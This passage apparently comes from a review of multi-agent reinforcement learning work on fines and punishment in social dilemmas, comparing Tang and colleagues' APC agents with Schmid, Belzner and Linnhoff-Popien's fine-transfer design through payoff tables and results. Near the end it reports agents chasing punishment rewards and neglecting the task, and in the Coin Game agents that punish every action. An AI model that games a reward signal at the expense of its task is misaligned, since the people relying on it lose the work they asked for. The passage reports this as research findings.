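| | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APC | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Punishing every detected defection | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |
| Untrained network for detecting defection | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 |

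Accurate detection was essential. Punishing less often made almost no difference when APC agents played one another, because they soon stopped defecting and there was little left to punish. It saved money only against opponents that ignored punishment, and those opponents could then keep defecting and face fewer and fewer fines.

Most of the comparison agents, including ordinary actor-critic and LOLA agents, could choose to punish but did not learn to do so effectively, which supports the view that punishment is hard to learn. APC agents punish according to a rule that their policies cannot change. If owners can switch off this rule, the second-order dilemma returns, because any owner's agent would lose less reward if it stopped punishing while the others continued.

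In the stag hunt, the fines solved a coordination failure rather than a case of defection. If each of the other three agents fines a hare hunter 0.4, the hunter loses 1.2 for a hare worth 1. Hunting hare, the safe option, then has a negative payoff, which gives agents more reason to try for the stag.

Another weakness is that designers must know how much an agent could gain by defecting, because Tang and colleagues chose each fine to outweigh that gain. If the payoffs in the public goods game became ten times as large, keeping would bring an extra 4, but four fines of 0.7, the level they used, would take away only 2.8. A further weakness is that the detection network looks for actions that harm the punisher, which do not always harm the group. For example, two agents that want the same apple could each classify the other as a defector.

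### When the fine goes to the punisher

In *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien give agents a reason to punish by paying the fine to the punisher. At each step, the agents form random pairs. Each agent chooses to cooperate or defect, and may also name an action to penalise in its partner. If the partner took that action, it pays the punisher the fine.

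The table compares this fine with others in the four-agent contribution game, when three agents contribute and one keeps its unit. The keeper would have earned 1 by contributing, so all three fines are large enough to deter it.

| | Keeper | Punisher | Each other contributor | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 1.5 | – | 0.5 | 3 |
| Group fine of 2 | -0.5 | – | -1.5 | -5 |
| Individual fine of 0.6, which costs the punisher 0.6 | 0.9 | -0.1 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
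| Individual fine of 0.6, paid to the punisher | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 3 |

Transferring reward to the agent that punishes leaves the group's total reward unchanged and makes punishing the most rewarding role among contributors. Agents don't need to model how others learn, because they receive the reward for a successful fine immediately.

Schmid and colleagues' independent Q-learners learned to cooperate fully in the two-player prisoner's dilemma after about 500 steps. In public goods games with 32, 64 and 128 agents, more than 90% cooperated when fines were available, while cooperation was low and unstable without them. An agent gained less than 1 by not contributing, but the fines in the 128-agent game ranged from 60 to 300, and larger fines produced more cooperation.

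Agents could fine one another for cooperating as well as for defecting. With 64 agents and a fine of 160, about 50 agents ended up cooperating and fining defection. Around 10 cooperated but fined cooperation, and about 4 defected and fined cooperation.

Those numbers imply that most agents had chosen the less profitable behaviour to penalise. An agent that penalises defection collects a fine only when it meets one of the 4 defectors, so it earns about 10 per step. If it penalised cooperation, it would collect from almost every partner and earn about 150. If most agents switched, they would punish cooperation more often than defection, and agents would no longer gain by cooperating.

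Schmid and colleagues found such cycles when they analysed the two-player game, which has no stable equilibrium once fines are available. They suggest that learning settled on cooperation because the agents explored less and less. By the end of training, an agent tried a random action once in 10,000 steps, so it had almost no chance of discovering the target with the higher reward. Agents that continued to explore might not have stayed cooperative.

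Tang and colleagues included this design in their comparison. It did worse than ordinary actor-critic learning in the snowdrift, stag hunt and foraging games, and they attribute this to agents pursuing rewards for punishing and neglecting the task. Another method gave agents a bonus for punishing in line with the rest of the group. In the Coin Game, both agents trained this way ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins.
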